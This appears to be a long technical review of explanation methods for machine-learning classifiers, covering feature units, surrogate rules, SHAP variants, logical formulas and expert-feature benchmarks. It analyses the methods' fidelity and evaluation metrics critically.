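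Cluster scores can also be added up across many texts. On the toxic comments, after subtracting influence on clean comments, a politician's surname scored 0.28 and "idiot" scored 0.17. The network gave the surname followed by "is an intellectual" a toxicity of 0.89. On the film reviews, "book" scored as high for the negative label as "worst". Ventura and colleagues traced this to reviewers who compare films unfavourably with the books they are based on. The totals are less reliable for words that share a cluster with influential ones. Even after the subtraction, "movie" scored 0.35 for the positive label, twice as much as "great".

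### What the survey tested

To see whether people agreed with the nPIR, Ventura and colleagues showed 108 participants 20 short texts (12 news articles and eight comments). Each text came with its predicted label and two highlighted features, one highly influential and one neutral. The participants rated each feature as "very relevant", "relevant" or "not relevant", giving 4,320 judgements. Influential features tended to get high ratings and neutral ones low ratings. The participants also agreed with each other fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.65 after the two "relevant" answers were combined, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Ventura and colleagues call this good, though Krippendorff's rule of thumb is at least 0.667 even for tentative conclusions.

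The survey used only texts that the networks had classified correctly. Given an article about software with the label "science and technology", a participant can pick out the relevant words without learning anything about the network. High ratings therefore show that the features were plausible on easy cases. On a misclassified text, the most useful explanation may be one that people reject. Participants would presumably have called "there" irrelevant to the review of *The Guardian*, which would have lowered the correlation even though the finding was a useful warning.

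The participants were researchers and students in computer science, and 76 per cent described themselves as expert users of machine learning. For ease of understanding, 79 per cent gave the explanations a score of 4 or 5 out of 5. These results do not show whether a content moderator or a film critic could reason with the features. They also do not show which kind of feature people understand best, because the survey did not compare parts of speech, sentences and clusters.

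### What the kinds add to each other

Ventura and colleagues recommend using the three kinds together because they reveal different aspects of a text, but the gain in coverage is small. On BERT, adding parts of speech and sentences to MLWE raises the share of reviews with at least one influential feature from 75 to 80 per cent, or from 86 to 90 per cent with pairs of features. On the LSTM, the share rises from 55 to 58 per cent. Readers who only need to find one influential feature could do nearly as well with MLWE alone.

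The overlap between the kinds matters more for a reader who also wants a feature with a name, and the published percentages give a lower limit for it. With pairs, parts of speech succeed on 70 per cent of reviews, MLWE on 86 per cent and at least one kind on 90 per cent. For at least 66 per cent of reviews (70 + 86 − 90), the reader can therefore have both a grammatical feature and a cluster that pass the threshold.

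With single features, parts of speech and sentences together cover at most 55 per cent of reviews (33 + 22), while all three kinds cover 80 per cent. For at least a quarter of the reviews, then, the only influential feature that T-EBAnO finds is an unnamed cluster. Allowing pairs reduces that share to between 0 and 20 per cent, but the features are much larger, such as "all adjectives and verbs".

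T-EBAnO pairs only features of the same kind, so it never tests a feature that combines two kinds, such as the adjectives inside a cluster. In the short review from the previous section, this combination would reduce the best cluster to "awful" and "bad". It would drop two words without losing any influence, and the remaining words could be described grammatically.

The same step would probably fail on the Stanwyck review, where deleting every adjective had no effect. Another option is to split the cluster at sentence boundaries. A reader could see the resulting fragments in context, including one containing "trivialized", but no single fragment might have the influence of the whole cluster. T-EBAnO could check by deleting each part in turn, which would take at most five extra runs of the network for the grammatical groups and one for each sentence with words in the cluster. Testing more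 parts would increase the chance of finding an influential one by luck, so the method would need a control with random parts of the same size.

A combined feature may also be only partly understandable. A reader given the feature "the adjectives in this cluster" knows what sort of words it contains, but not why the network groups these adjectives and leaves out the others.

### The cost of keeping words together

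Later researchers have tested a related restriction that allows only unbroken stretches of text. In *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2022) started with every word as its own group. At each step they merged the two groups that interacted most, meaning that removing one group most changed the other's score. They continued until one group contained the whole text, which gave scores at many levels between a word and the full input.

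Earlier methods of this type merge only neighbouring groups, so that every group is a readable phrase. Ju and colleagues dropped that rule. In one of their examples, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the answer depends on "available" in the first sentence and "has a" in the second. A phrase containing both would also have to include every word between them.

Ju and colleagues compared free merging, merging of neighbours only and random merging on a BERT network, using one dataset of film-review sentences and another of sentence pairs. Blanking out the highest-scoring words reduced the network's accuracy most with free merging, whatever share of the words was removed. Merging neighbours came second and clearly beat random merging. Random merging produced just as many groups, but it was only slightly better than scoring single words on the film reviews and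 no better on the sentence pairs. In this experiment, having more candidates to score explains little of the gain, and keeping phrases whole reduces faithfulness somewhat but preserves most of the benefit. Ju and colleagues support their claim that the free groups are easy to understand with examples rather than a test with readers.

Researchers still disagree about whether to group words from any position or use only phrases. *PE* (2024), which presents a faster way to build groups of words from any position, argues that phrases alone can miss connections between distant words. *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans* (2023) argues that words from arbitrary positions may not form a coherent unit. Its method comes close to combining different kinds of feature, since it uses the network's interactions between individual words to find pairs of phrases, one from each part of the input (for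 example, one from a claim and one from the evidence for it).

*Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) compared these phrase pairs with single words and word pairs. The study used BERT and a second network, BART, on two datasets that require reasoning across two pieces of text, and gave each kind of explanation the same number of words. Deleting the top single words changed the prediction more often than deleting the top phrase pairs. But keeping only the phrase pairs preserved the prediction better, and phrase pairs also most closely matched the interactions that human annotators had marked.

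Whether readable phrases are less faithful therefore depends on the test, probably because phrases include filler words. These use up part of the word limit when the tester deletes the phrases, but leave the network with more natural text when the tester keeps the phrases instead. Sun and colleagues describe a trade-off between deletion results and plausibility, and suggest combining kinds of explanation as a next step.

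### From sentences down to words

Another way to combine units is to start with large ones and divide only those that matter. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes MExGen, a program that does this to explain text a language model has written, such as a summary or an answer. MExGen splits the input into sentences and measures how much the output changes when some of them are missing. It then divides the most influential sentences into phrases or words, leaves the rest whole and scores this mixture of units. All the boundaries come from ordinary grammar, and the model's responses determine which sentences are divided.

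On three datasets, deleting the parts of the text that MExGen ranked highest changed the output more than deleting those chosen by PartitionSHAP, a version of SHAP for long texts. The advantage of MExGen's main variant ranged from large (14.7 against 10.7 for one summarisation model) to small (61.2 against 59.4 for question answering). The two methods differ in how they calculate scores as well as in their units, so the units may not explain the advantage.

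Working down from sentences to words can also miss evidence. Boyle, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *CafGa* that MExGen may overlook important words in a sentence that doesn't score highly. In the short review, either sentence is enough for a negative label, so a method that deletes one sentence at a time wouldn't score either highly and would never go on to test "awful" and "bad". MExGen's main variants sometimes delete several units at once, which should make this failure less likely.

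A method can also work upwards from tokens, the words or word fragments that a model reads. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) scores each token and averages the scores within each sentence. This avoids missing a sentence in the first step, but one decisive word in a long sentence will have little effect on the average.

The best unit may depend on the scoring method. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces the sources of a language model's statements in long conversations. In its tests, sentences worked better than words for two methods based on the model's attention weights. Those weights tend to spike on punctuation and other uninformative tokens, and averaging over a sentence smooths out the spikes. A third method, AttnTrace, did better with words but needed too many runs of the model to be practical. *The Query Channel* (2026) argues that very fine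 units may be impossible to score faithfully with a fixed number of runs, though it leaves experiments on text to future work.

Evidence is mixed on whether readers benefit from several levels. Monteiro Paes and colleagues surveyed 88 machine learning practitioners and found no significant preference between explanations that used only whole sentences and those that divided some sentences further. Boyle and colleagues had more success when people chose the boundaries themselves. Their program, CafGa, lets a user select any phrase as a unit and then shows how well the resulting scores perform in a deletion test. In one example, a language model advised against a restaurant that served only steak tartare, because the customer disliked raw meat. Scoring whole sentences gave a fidelity of 0.77. Separating phrases such as "signature and only dish" raised it to 0.96 and made the explanation more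 specific.

Ten people used CafGa to make explanations, and four machine learning experts then compared these with explanations from MExGen and PartitionSHAP. The experts preferred the human-made explanations 64 per cent of the time, MExGen's 28 per cent and PartitionSHAP's 8 per cent. The result is preliminary because there were only four judges, and it measures how helpful the explanations seemed. But it suggests that a person who can see a fidelity score may find units that are both readable and faithful, although this takes manual work.

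In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) directly tested whether two levels are better than one. They used MExGen to explain three language models' answers to questions about short passages. A separate language model, GPT-5-mini, then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage, with and without the explanation. The table shows how many percentage points the explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

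| Model explained | Top sentence | Top word | Top sentence and its top word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | +16.9 | −0.3 | +8.9 |
| Mistral-7B | +9.9 | −1.1 | +8.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.7 | +0.6 | +8.8 |

Adding the word made the sentence less useful for all three models. The average gap was wider when the top three units of each kind were shown, as sentences gained 16.9 points and the combination gained 8.1. The added words may have led the predictor to use details that mattered only for the original question. Human readers might handle the combination better, and Hong and Roth leave open how closely a language model's predictions match those of people. In a second test, they trained a smaller model on the explanations, and the gains for sentences and words did not follow the same pattern.

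## Translating a finished model's inputs into coarser features

In Hong and Roth's test, whole sentences helped predict a model's answers far more than single words. *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (Ramon, Martens and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar advantage for coarse units when a short list of rules has to imitate a whole classifier. This seems to contradict the trade-off between faithfulness and understandability, because people find the coarse units easier to read but the classifier computes with the fine ones.

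The classifiers learn from text or from records of behaviour, such as the Facebook pages a person has liked. Such data has thousands of features, but each person has only a few of them. Ramon and colleagues cite an earlier study in which liking the page "Curly Fries" was among the best predictors of high intelligence. Users in that study had liked an average of 170 pages out of 55,814, so a single page explains very few predictions. The proposed remedy is the "metafeature", a group of raw features that the rules treat as one.

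### Short rules from long lists of features

Ramon and colleagues used seven behavioural datasets and two text datasets. Their classifiers were logistic regressions, not neural networks. These models have no hidden layers and add up a weight for every feature present, but thousands of weights are still too many to read.

Experts had already sorted the features of two data sets into categories, with 50 for Facebook pages and 18 for films. Ramon and colleagues also made groups from the data for all nine data sets, using non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates the large table of people and pages by the product of two smaller tables. One of these tables records how strongly each page belongs to each of k groups. They put every page in its strongest group and described each person by the share of their likes in each group. They tried values of k from 10 to 1,000 and kept the one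 with the best fidelity on held-out data.

These data-driven groups bring together pages that the same people tend to like. They are neither defined by humans nor derived from the classifier, which influences only how many groups there are.

The explanation is a decision tree, a branching series of questions about the features, trained to reproduce the classifier's predictions instead of the true labels. Ramon and colleagues allowed at most five questions in a row, which gives at most 32 rules. The table shows the rules' fidelity on new data, in per cent. The third column gives a rough baseline. Each classifier predicts the positive class about as often as it occurs in its training data, so always predicting the more common class would give about this fidelity.

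| Data and prediction | Raw features | Always the commoner answer | Rules on raw features | Rules on data-driven groups | Rules on expert groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, small (gender) | 1,682 | 71 | 72.4 | 75.3 | – |
| MovieLens, large (gender) | 3,883 | 72 | 75.5 | 78.9 | 71.5 |
| Airline tweets (sentiment) | 5,183 | 84 | 90.5 | 90.8 | – |
| Facebook likes (gender) | 5,357 | 68 | 75.1 | 81.7 | 77.7 |
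| Yahoo film viewing (gender) | 11,915 | 71 | 77.3 | 80.4 | – |
| Supermarket purchases (age) | 23,719 | 55 | 68.7 | 69.4 | – |
| News posts (topic) | 41,356 | 96 | 96.4 | 96.1 | – |
| Libimseti profile ratings (gender) | 166,353 | 55 | 77.2 | 94.5 | – |
| Flickr photos (popularity) | 190,991 | 63 | 63.2 | 83.7 | – |

Data-driven groups gave higher fidelity than raw features on eight of the nine data sets, and the average gain across all nine was six points. The rules also predicted the true labels more accurately, by 2.4 points on average, but this difference was not statistically significant.

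Coarser features did not clearly make the extracted rules more stable. Ramon and colleagues measured stability by extracting the rules again from ten resampled versions of the training data and comparing which features appeared in them. On the large MovieLens set, the average overlap rose from 9 per cent with raw features to 75 per cent with ten data-driven groups. On the airline tweets, which needed 700 groups, it fell from 33 to 18 per cent. Part of the instability comes from forming the data-driven groups again for each resample. Expert categories stay fixed, and their overlap was 46 per cent on MovieLens and 50 per cent on Facebook, compared with 9 and 12 per cent for raw features.

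### Why the coarse unit wins when the list is short

Suppose a classifier recognises football fans by 300 club pages, each with the same weight, and every fan has liked three of them. A question about one page then identifies 1 per cent of the fans. A decision tree five questions deep can check only five pages before classifying someone who has liked none of them, so it misses at least 95 per cent of the fans. A single question about the share of a person's likes that are club pages could identify them all.

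The Flickr result looks like an extreme case. The average feature occurs in about one photo in 10,000, and the rules on raw features did barely better than always predicting "unpopular". A second score, which measures how well the rules pick out the photos the classifier labels popular, was below 1 per cent for raw features and 78 per cent for groups.

With no limit on length, rules about raw features should overtake rules about groups in faithfulness. The classifier is itself a function of the raw features, so a long enough list of rules about them could reproduce it exactly. Rules about groups can't distinguish two people with the same share of likes in every group, even if the classifier treats their pages differently. Ramon and colleagues stopped at 32 rules, and their experiments don't show where raw features would catch up. They cite earlier work on text in which rules about raw features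 came close to the model but numbered in the hundreds. Which features give the more faithful explanation therefore depends on how much complexity the reader can handle.

The trade-off does appear between the two kinds of group. Expert categories were less faithful than data-driven groups on both data sets where Ramon and colleagues could test them, by 4 points on Facebook and 7 on MovieLens. On MovieLens they were also less faithful than raw features, and no better than always giving the more common answer, even though there were 18 expert categories and only ten data-driven groups. One possible reason is that men and women watch different films within the same category, so weights of opposite sign cancel, as they did for the adjectives in the toy review. However, expert categories have names, whereas Ramon and colleagues assume, without having tested it with people, that readers can make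 sense of the data-driven groups.

### Scoring features that the network cannot take as input

Fitting a decision tree requires only a table of readable features and the classifier's predictions. LIME and SHAP also require a way to turn features back into inputs, because they change the features and run the network again. For example, if the feature is "smiling" and the network takes pixels, they need an image of the same face not smiling. *Human-interpretable model explainability on high-dimensional data* (2020) provides such a mapping from readable features to inputs.

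Bitton, Malach and colleagues (2022), in *Latent SHAP*, argue that such a map is often impossible, since an abstract feature corresponds to many different inputs. Their method needs only a one-way translation h, from an input to its human features. To explain one photograph, it works as follows:

1. It samples other photographs as a background set and translates them into human features.
2. It makes mixtures of pixels by copying parts of the photograph into the background photographs. It runs the network on each mixture and also translates it. The result is a reference list that pairs human features with the network's predictions.
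3. It makes mixtures of human features by copying some attributes of the photograph, such as "smiling", into the background set's lists of attributes. The network cannot process these mixtures.
4. It estimates what the network would have predicted for each of them from the reference list, giving more weight to entries with similar attributes.
5. It averages the estimates for each selection of copied attributes and fits a weighted sum, as SHAP does. The weights in that sum are the attributes' scores.

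The fourth step replaces the missing map. For a mixture of attributes z and reference inputs x₁, x₂, …, the estimate is

f(z) ≈ Σ wᵢ f(xᵢ), with wᵢ proportional to exp(π(z, h(xᵢ)))

where π measures how close two lists of attributes are and lies between 0 and 1. The weights must add up to 1.

In the first controlled test, Bitton and colleagues trained a simple classifier to decide whether the first four of eight numbers add up to more than the last four. They translated the inputs with principal component analysis, as T-EBAnO does, but kept every component. This made the translation exactly reversible, so ordinary SHAP could compute the correct scores. With 200 background examples, the average cosine similarity between Latent SHAP's scores and the correct ones was 0.93, where 1 means that the scores are in the same proportions. Adding a little noise to the translation lowered the similarity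 to between 0.78 and 0.90. Computing scores for the original eight numbers and then translating those scores matched the correct ones very poorly.

The published formula looks weak on the size of the scores. Because π never exceeds 1, the closest reference entry gets at most 2.7 times the weight of the most distant one, so a program that followed the formula literally would produce estimates close to a plain average of the whole list. Scores that were too small could still pass the test, because cosine similarity ignores size.

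The second controlled test, in the journal version, *Toward practical human-interpretable explanations* (2025), uses dSprites, a public collection of computer-drawn shapes. Software drew each image from a known shape, size, rotation and position, so the human features are known too. The journal version presents both tests as validating the method's fidelity.

### Inputs that look alike in human features

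Useful human features usually leave out detail, so different inputs can share the same features. The first test could not show what happens in that case, because its translation was reversible and gave every input a different description. Explanations that used every dSprites factor would have much the same limitation, because those factors determine the picture.

Suppose two photographs have identical attributes, but the network gives one a score of 0.9 and the other 0.1. If both are in the reference list, they receive the same weight in every estimate and together count as two photographs scoring 0.5, so the estimates lose whatever made the network score them differently. Latent SHAP builds part of its list from the photograph being explained, so the two might still receive slightly different explanations, but the difference would be assigned to attributes that are the same in both photographs.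 Bitton and colleagues do not test such cases.

A better estimate would not recover the loss. The variance of the network's output f splits exactly into two parts,

Var(f) = Var(E[f | z]) + E[Var(f | z)]

The variation in a network's output has two parts. The first is how much the average output changes with the human features z. The second is how much the output still varies among inputs with the same z. No scores assigned to those features can account for this second part, so it belongs to the remainder, the part of the network's behaviour that the available human-defined features leave unexplained.

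In an applied example, Bitton and colleagues trained a network to predict the label "attractive" in CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities with 40 yes-or-no labels. A second network translated the photographs into coarser features by predicting the other 39 labels, including "smiling" and "heavy makeup". SHAP's map of influential pixels can highlight a mouth without showing whether the smile or the lipstick mattered, whereas Latent SHAP gives each attribute its own score. Faces classified as attractive tended to have a few large positive scores, and the others had many small negative ones.

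Bitton and colleagues argue that the scores make sense because they match correlations in the data. For example, makeup is correlated with the label "attractive" and receives positive scores. But the method averages predictions over similar faces, so it could produce this pattern even if the network ignored makeup. If the network responded only to studio lighting, and people in studio photographs usually wore makeup, makeup would still receive positive scores. The scores also depend on the background set. In one explanation, "high cheekbones" was the seventh most important attribute with 50 background photographs but was not in the top nine with 150.

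### Formulas built from words

Merging or translating features discards distinctions the model may use. *Towards Symbolic XAI* (Schnake, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, 2024) keeps the original words and builds larger units from them using "and" (∧) and "absent" (¬), which together can express any logical relationship between words.

The method first splits a prediction into contributions from every subset of the words. In the perturbation-based version, a single word's contribution is the network's score for that word alone. A pair's contribution is the score for the pair minus the scores for its two members, and larger subsets follow the same pattern. A formula's relevance is the sum of the contributions from all subsets in which the formula is true, though some versions weight the terms.

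Suppose a network gives "never" a score of −1, "dull" −3 and "never dull" +2, where positive numbers mean a favourable review. The pair's own contribution is 2 − (−1) − (−3) = 6.

| Formula | Contributions included | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| dull | −3, +6 | +3 |
| dull ∧ ¬never | −3 | −3 |
| never ∧ ¬dull | −1 | −1 |
| never ∧ dull | +6 | +6 |

A deletion test would give the result in the first row. Deleting "dull" lowers the score from +2 to −1, so the word seems to be praise. The other rows show that it counts against the film unless "never" is present. In Schnake and colleagues' example, "That was not bad", the words "not" and "bad" had high relevance together but little separately.

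Researchers can also choose a formula that matches the question human annotators answered. In one set of film-review sentences, annotators rated each phrase without seeing the rest of the sentence, and the formula "this phrase, with everything else absent" matched their ratings better than the phrase's relevance in context did. In another set, annotators read the whole review, and relevance in context matched their ratings better.

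The number of subsets doubles with every extra word and passes a million at 20 words. Schnake and colleagues therefore compute contributions only for subsets of up to four features when they search for the formula that best summarises a prediction. They also search only formulas that people can read, in which each unit is an unbroken stretch of words and "and" appears at most twice. As a result, the method cannot capture an interaction among five words or find a formula that is accurate but long.

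Schnake and colleagues tried the search on sentences of the form "A but B" in which the two halves disagree and the second gives the overall verdict. For "Strange it is, but delightfully so", the best formula was ¬(Strange it is) ∧ delightfully. Over 36 such sentences, the best formula required words from the first half to be absent 94 per cent of the time and words from the second half to be present 84 per cent of the time. This suggests that the BERT network's output depends little on whatever comes before "but". When they gave the network only the second halves of 410 sentences, its accuracy fell from 84.6 to 84.4 per cent, a net loss of one sentence. That supports this reading, but comparing the network's answers on full and half sentences would have been a more direct test, because it could be right equally often on both while making mistakes on different sentences.

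Schnake and colleagues also tested the formulas by removing words one by one to change the network's output as much as possible, and the formulas did better than two methods that score single words. However, in the perturbation version with equal weights, the relevance of "these words absent" is defined as the network's output without those words, so choosing words by their relevance comes close to optimising the test result directly.

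### What high fidelity can miss

For explanations that can make their own predictions, *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) defines faithfulness as fidelity. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, objects that a surrogate can have high fidelity and still miss what makes the network better than a simpler model.

Eshbaugh trained small networks to predict numbers and then fitted a linear surrogate, a weighted sum of the inputs, to each network's output. The measure of fit is R², the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for. It is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average. On medical insurance costs, the surrogate matched the network with an R² of 0.92. The other figures measure success at predicting the actual costs:

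| Model | R² on actual costs |
|---|---|
| Network | 0.87 |
| Linear model trained on the data | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate trained on the network | 0.67 |

The network's advantage over the linear model must come from something a weighted sum cannot express, and this falls in the 8 per cent of the network's output that the surrogate misses. A score of 0.92 therefore does not show that the surrogate has captured nearly everything important, because the surrogate misses what justified using a network.

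The surrogate also did worse than the ordinary linear model, which is more surprising. If the network's errors were unrelated to the inputs, fitting a weighted sum to its output or to the real costs should give nearly the same result. The gap suggests that this network made systematic errors, which the surrogate copied, or that something went wrong in the fitting. Repeating the experiment with other networks would help show whether such a large drop is typical.

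A second experiment compared fidelity inside and outside the range of the training data. Eshbaugh trained a network on house prices in middle-income areas of California, then tested it both on those areas and on the richest tenth. The surrogate's fit to the network was about 0.65 in both groups, even though the surrogate predicted actual prices clearly less accurately than the network in the middle-income areas and more accurately in the richest.

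The surrogates can still be faithful, because an explanation of a network should reproduce its mistakes. An explanation that corrected them would describe a different model. But Eshbaugh's results count against inferring from a high fidelity figure that the surrogate shows why the network predicts well.

A surrogate can also achieve high fidelity by learning what the explanation failed to provide. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) criticises earlier measures for using surrogates that are too complex or that leave out the importance scores the explanation gives to its features. It proposes a linear surrogate with no trainable parameters of its own, which leaves less room for such learning.

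A fidelity figure is more informative when compared with that of a simple baseline. The 96 per cent for news posts in Ramon and colleagues' experiments is unimpressive because always answering "not about atheism" would do about as well. For a network, a simple model trained on the same data is a harder baseline to beat. If that model gives the same answer as the network in 90 per cent of cases, a surrogate with 90 per cent fidelity may match the network in none of the cases where the simple model doesn't, so the surrogate's fidelity on those cases is the number to report.

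## Measuring whether features match what experts use

A feature that is short or has a familiar name, the standard used so far, can still confuse people who use a model at work. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) describes a year spent with social workers who decide which reports of possible child abuse to investigate. A model gave each report a risk score from 1 to 20, using a weighted sum of more than 400 features. A weighted sum is one of the simplest kinds of model, and the features had readable English names, but the social workers were still confused, mostly by the features. One feature was "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Another lowered the risk score because both parents' dates of birth were missing, and one expert could not imagine how that protected a child.

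Zytek and colleagues conclude that "interpretable" covers several properties, and that different users need different ones.

| Property | Meaning | Example that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Correlates with what the model predicts | A car's colour, for its top speed |
| Model-ready | Has the format the model was trained on | A colour name, where the model needs numbers |
| Readable | Uses words or codes the user knows | "x12" |
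| Human-worded | Matches how the user would say it | "gender is male: TRUE" |
| Understandable | Refers to something real that the user can reason about | The logarithm of humidity |
| Meaningful | Has a connection to the outcome that the user can believe in | Missing dates of birth, for risk |

Developers mostly want predictive, model-ready features, but the social workers needed features that were understandable, meaningful and worded in natural language. Preferences also differed between professions. Heart surgeons and other clinicians wanted to see a patient's pulse signal instead of its average, while education researchers wanted counts of forum posts and similar activities combined into a single "participation" feature.

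Some changes of wording lose no information, such as replacing "gender is male: TRUE" with "Gender: male". Combining features is riskier, and Zytek and colleagues warn that it can make an explanation less faithful to the model or even deceive people. In their example, a model that predicts reoffending raises the predicted risk for black defendants, and a developer could hide this by placing race inside a broad feature called "socioeconomic factors". Insisting on meaningful features carries a similar risk, because the explanation would omit the missing dates of birth while the model went on using them.

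One solution is to train the model on readable features from the start. In *Building explainability into the components of machine-learning models* (Zewe, 2022), Zytek says that doing this for the child-welfare model made an "almost negligible" difference to its performance. But that model already used hand-made features, so the result is weak evidence about networks that work from pixels or word embeddings.

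### A benchmark built on expert features

Zytek and colleagues reviewed 106 papers on interpretable features and found only one that had measured interpretability with users. Jin, Havaldar and colleagues (2024) tried to automate such measurement in *The FIX Benchmark* (Features Interpretable to eXperts). They worked with specialists to choose six datasets and define what an expert feature would be in each.

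| Data | Prediction | Expert features |
|---|---|---|
| Maps of matter in the universe | Two cosmological quantities | Voids (large, thinly filled regions) and dense clusters |
| Brightness of objects in the sky over time | Type of object, such as a supernova | Periods when brightness at one wavelength follows a straight line |
| Wikipedia editors' messages in four languages | Politeness | Word categories such as gratitude and apology |
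| Reddit comments | Emotion | Words with related positions on a psychological map of emotions |
| Chest X-rays | 14 conditions | 14 anatomical structures, such as the heart and left lung |
| Pictures from gallbladder surgery | Where it is safe to cut | Liver, gallbladder and the hepatocystic triangle beside it |

Surgeons outlined the structures in the surgical pictures by hand. For the X-rays, another neural network drew the outlines, so a high score there means agreement with that network and only indirectly with radiologists. For the other four datasets, which have no outlines, a formula approved by specialists rates each proposed feature.

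The measure, FIXScore, starts from ExpertAlign, a rating between 0 and 1 for one feature. Where outlines exist, it is the best overlap between the proposed feature g and any expert feature g*:

ExpertAlign(g) = max over g* of |g ∩ g*| / |g ∪ g*|

The fraction is the number of pixels the two regions share divided by the number in at least one of them. Each pixel then receives the average rating of the proposed features that contain it, or zero if none do. FIXScore is the average of these values over all pixels. For text, the same calculation uses words instead of pixels.

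Suppose a picture has ten pixels, of which the liver fills five, the gallbladder three and the triangle two.

| Proposed features | Calculation | FIXScore |
|---|---|---|
| The three exact outlines | Every pixel gets 1 | 1.00 |
| The whole picture as one feature | Every pixel gets 5/10 | 0.50 |
| The exact gallbladder and nothing else | Three pixels get 1, seven get 0 | 0.30 |
| Ten separate pixels | (5 × 1/5 + 3 × 1/3 + 2 × 1/2) / 10 | 0.30 |

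Uncovered pixels score zero, so a method can't score well by proposing one easy feature. Repeating a perfect set of features doesn't raise the score. But a single feature covering the whole image scores higher than a perfect outline of the gallbladder, even though it doesn't distinguish any part of the image from another.

### When one feature covers everything

The same thing happened with real surgical pictures. These are the scores from the latest version of the benchmark:

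| Method | Gallbladder surgery | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 0.465 | 0.215 |
| Random groups of pixels | 0.108 | 0.043 |
| Square patches | 0.033 | 0.100 |
| Quickshift (joins similar neighbouring pixels) | 0.266 | 0.342 |
| Segment Anything (a network that outlines objects) | 0.364 | 0.315 |
| Clusters of a network's embeddings | 0.284 | 0.263 |
| CRAFT (concepts from a network's embeddings) | 0.028 | 0.118 |

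The overlap between the whole picture and an expert region is the share of the picture that the region fills. A score of 0.465 therefore means that the largest region fills 46.5 per cent of a surgical picture on average. That region may not be an organ, because the surgeons' labels include "background", which the program may count as a region.

A single feature that covers the whole picture is useless in an explanation, because it could only show that the picture mattered. T-EBAnO discourages such features by rewarding brevity, but FIXScore has no term for brevity. The whole-picture score is best read as a baseline that a method has to beat before its own score is evidence that it found anything. Several methods beat it on the X-rays, but none does on the surgical pictures. A method that scores below the baseline may still be more useful to a surgeon than the whole-picture feature. For example,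 Segment Anything might outline the gallbladder well but score lower because it cuts the liver into pieces.

On the maps of matter, every method except CRAFT scored between 0.548 and 0.559 because of how the score is calculated. The formula multiplies the share of a feature's pixels that lie in voids or clusters by a purity factor of at most 1. If each pixel belongs to exactly one feature, these shares average out to the share for the whole map, wherever the boundaries run, so no division of the map can score higher than that. The whole map, taken as one feature, should already score close to this limit, because cluster pixels are rare and nearly all the other scored pixels belong to voids. The dataset can therefore do little to distinguish good features from bad ones.

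The brightness data were more informative. Treating the whole record as one feature scored 0.015, and dividing it into equal periods scored at most 0.056, but clustering the periods by their measurements scored 0.262.

### Why single words win on text

For the two text datasets, Jin and colleagues report that single words match expert features best.

| Features | Politeness | Emotion |
|---|---|---|
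| Whole text | 0.607 | 0.010 |
| Sentences | 0.611 | 0.012 |
| Phrases | 0.635 | 0.020 |
| Random groups of words | 0.648 | 0.030 |
| Single words | 0.685 | 0.118 |

The politeness formula guarantees that single words score at least as high as any division of the text into larger groups. The program represents each category of the politeness lexicon, such as gratitude, by the average embedding of its words. It scores a feature by the average similarity between the feature's words and the closest category. Words in a group must all be compared with the same category, while a single word is compared with whichever category is closest to it. The measure therefore can't rate "could you possibly" above its three separate words, even though a linguist might consider the phrase a better unit.

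The emotion scores are harder to trust. The formula places words on a plane whose axes are how pleasant and how intense an emotion is, on which emotions should lie near a circle. It combines a feature's distance from the circle with the distances between its words:

ExpertAlign(g) = tanh(exp(−Signal × Relatedness))

Signal is the average distance to the circle, and Relatedness is the average distance between the words, so smaller values of both are better. A single word's distance from itself is zero, so its score is tanh(1), or 0.76, whether the word is "furious" or "the". Single words would again automatically get the best score, but that score would be 0.76, not the reported 0.118, so the program must compute something other than the printed formula.

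### Concepts that preserve the prediction

FIXScore compares features with expert knowledge. It doesn't test how the network responds to those features, so it can't measure faithfulness. The experts' own outlines score a perfect 1 for any network, even an untrained one. By contrast, Shanklin and colleagues analyse faithfulness measures as ways of assessing a fixed model by its responses to chosen pairs of inputs.

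CRAFT shows how separate the two kinds of test are. On the surgical pictures, it did worse than random groups of pixels, perhaps because its concepts left much of each picture uncovered. A low score of this kind could result from following the network closely. *FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether CRAFT does follow the network closely, using ordinary photographs and celebrity portraits.

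CRAFT crops many pictures of one category and records the network's embedding of each crop at a late layer in a table A. It then approximates A by the product UWᵀ using non-negative matrix factorisation, the technique that grouped Facebook pages in the previous section. Each column of W is a concept, and U records how strongly each concept is present in each crop. CRAFT can split a concept further in the same way. It ranks concepts by how much the network's output varies when their strengths vary, and a person interprets each concept by looking at the crops where it is strongest.

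CRAFT's factorisation is fitted to reproduce the embeddings, but a small error in an embedding can greatly affect the prediction. Bhusal and colleagues took photographs that a network had classified correctly and replaced their embeddings with CRAFT's approximations. For the category "train", only 40 per cent of the predictions were still correct.

FACE, their alternative, adds a penalty for changing the prediction:

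minimise ½‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ KL(h(A) ‖ h(UWᵀ))

Here h is the part of the network that produces the prediction, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and KL measures the difference between two sets of probabilities and is zero when they are equal. The table compares the methods on the ResNet-34 network. In the deletion test, Bhusal and colleagues remove concepts from the embedding in order of importance, and a higher score means accuracy falls faster.

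| Pictures | KL, CRAFT | KL, FACE | Deletion, CRAFT | Deletion, FACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.240 | 0.220 | 0.752 | 0.891 |
| COCO | 0.600 | 0.458 | 0.691 | 0.894 |
| CelebA | 0.110 | 0.021 | 0.604 | 0.635 |

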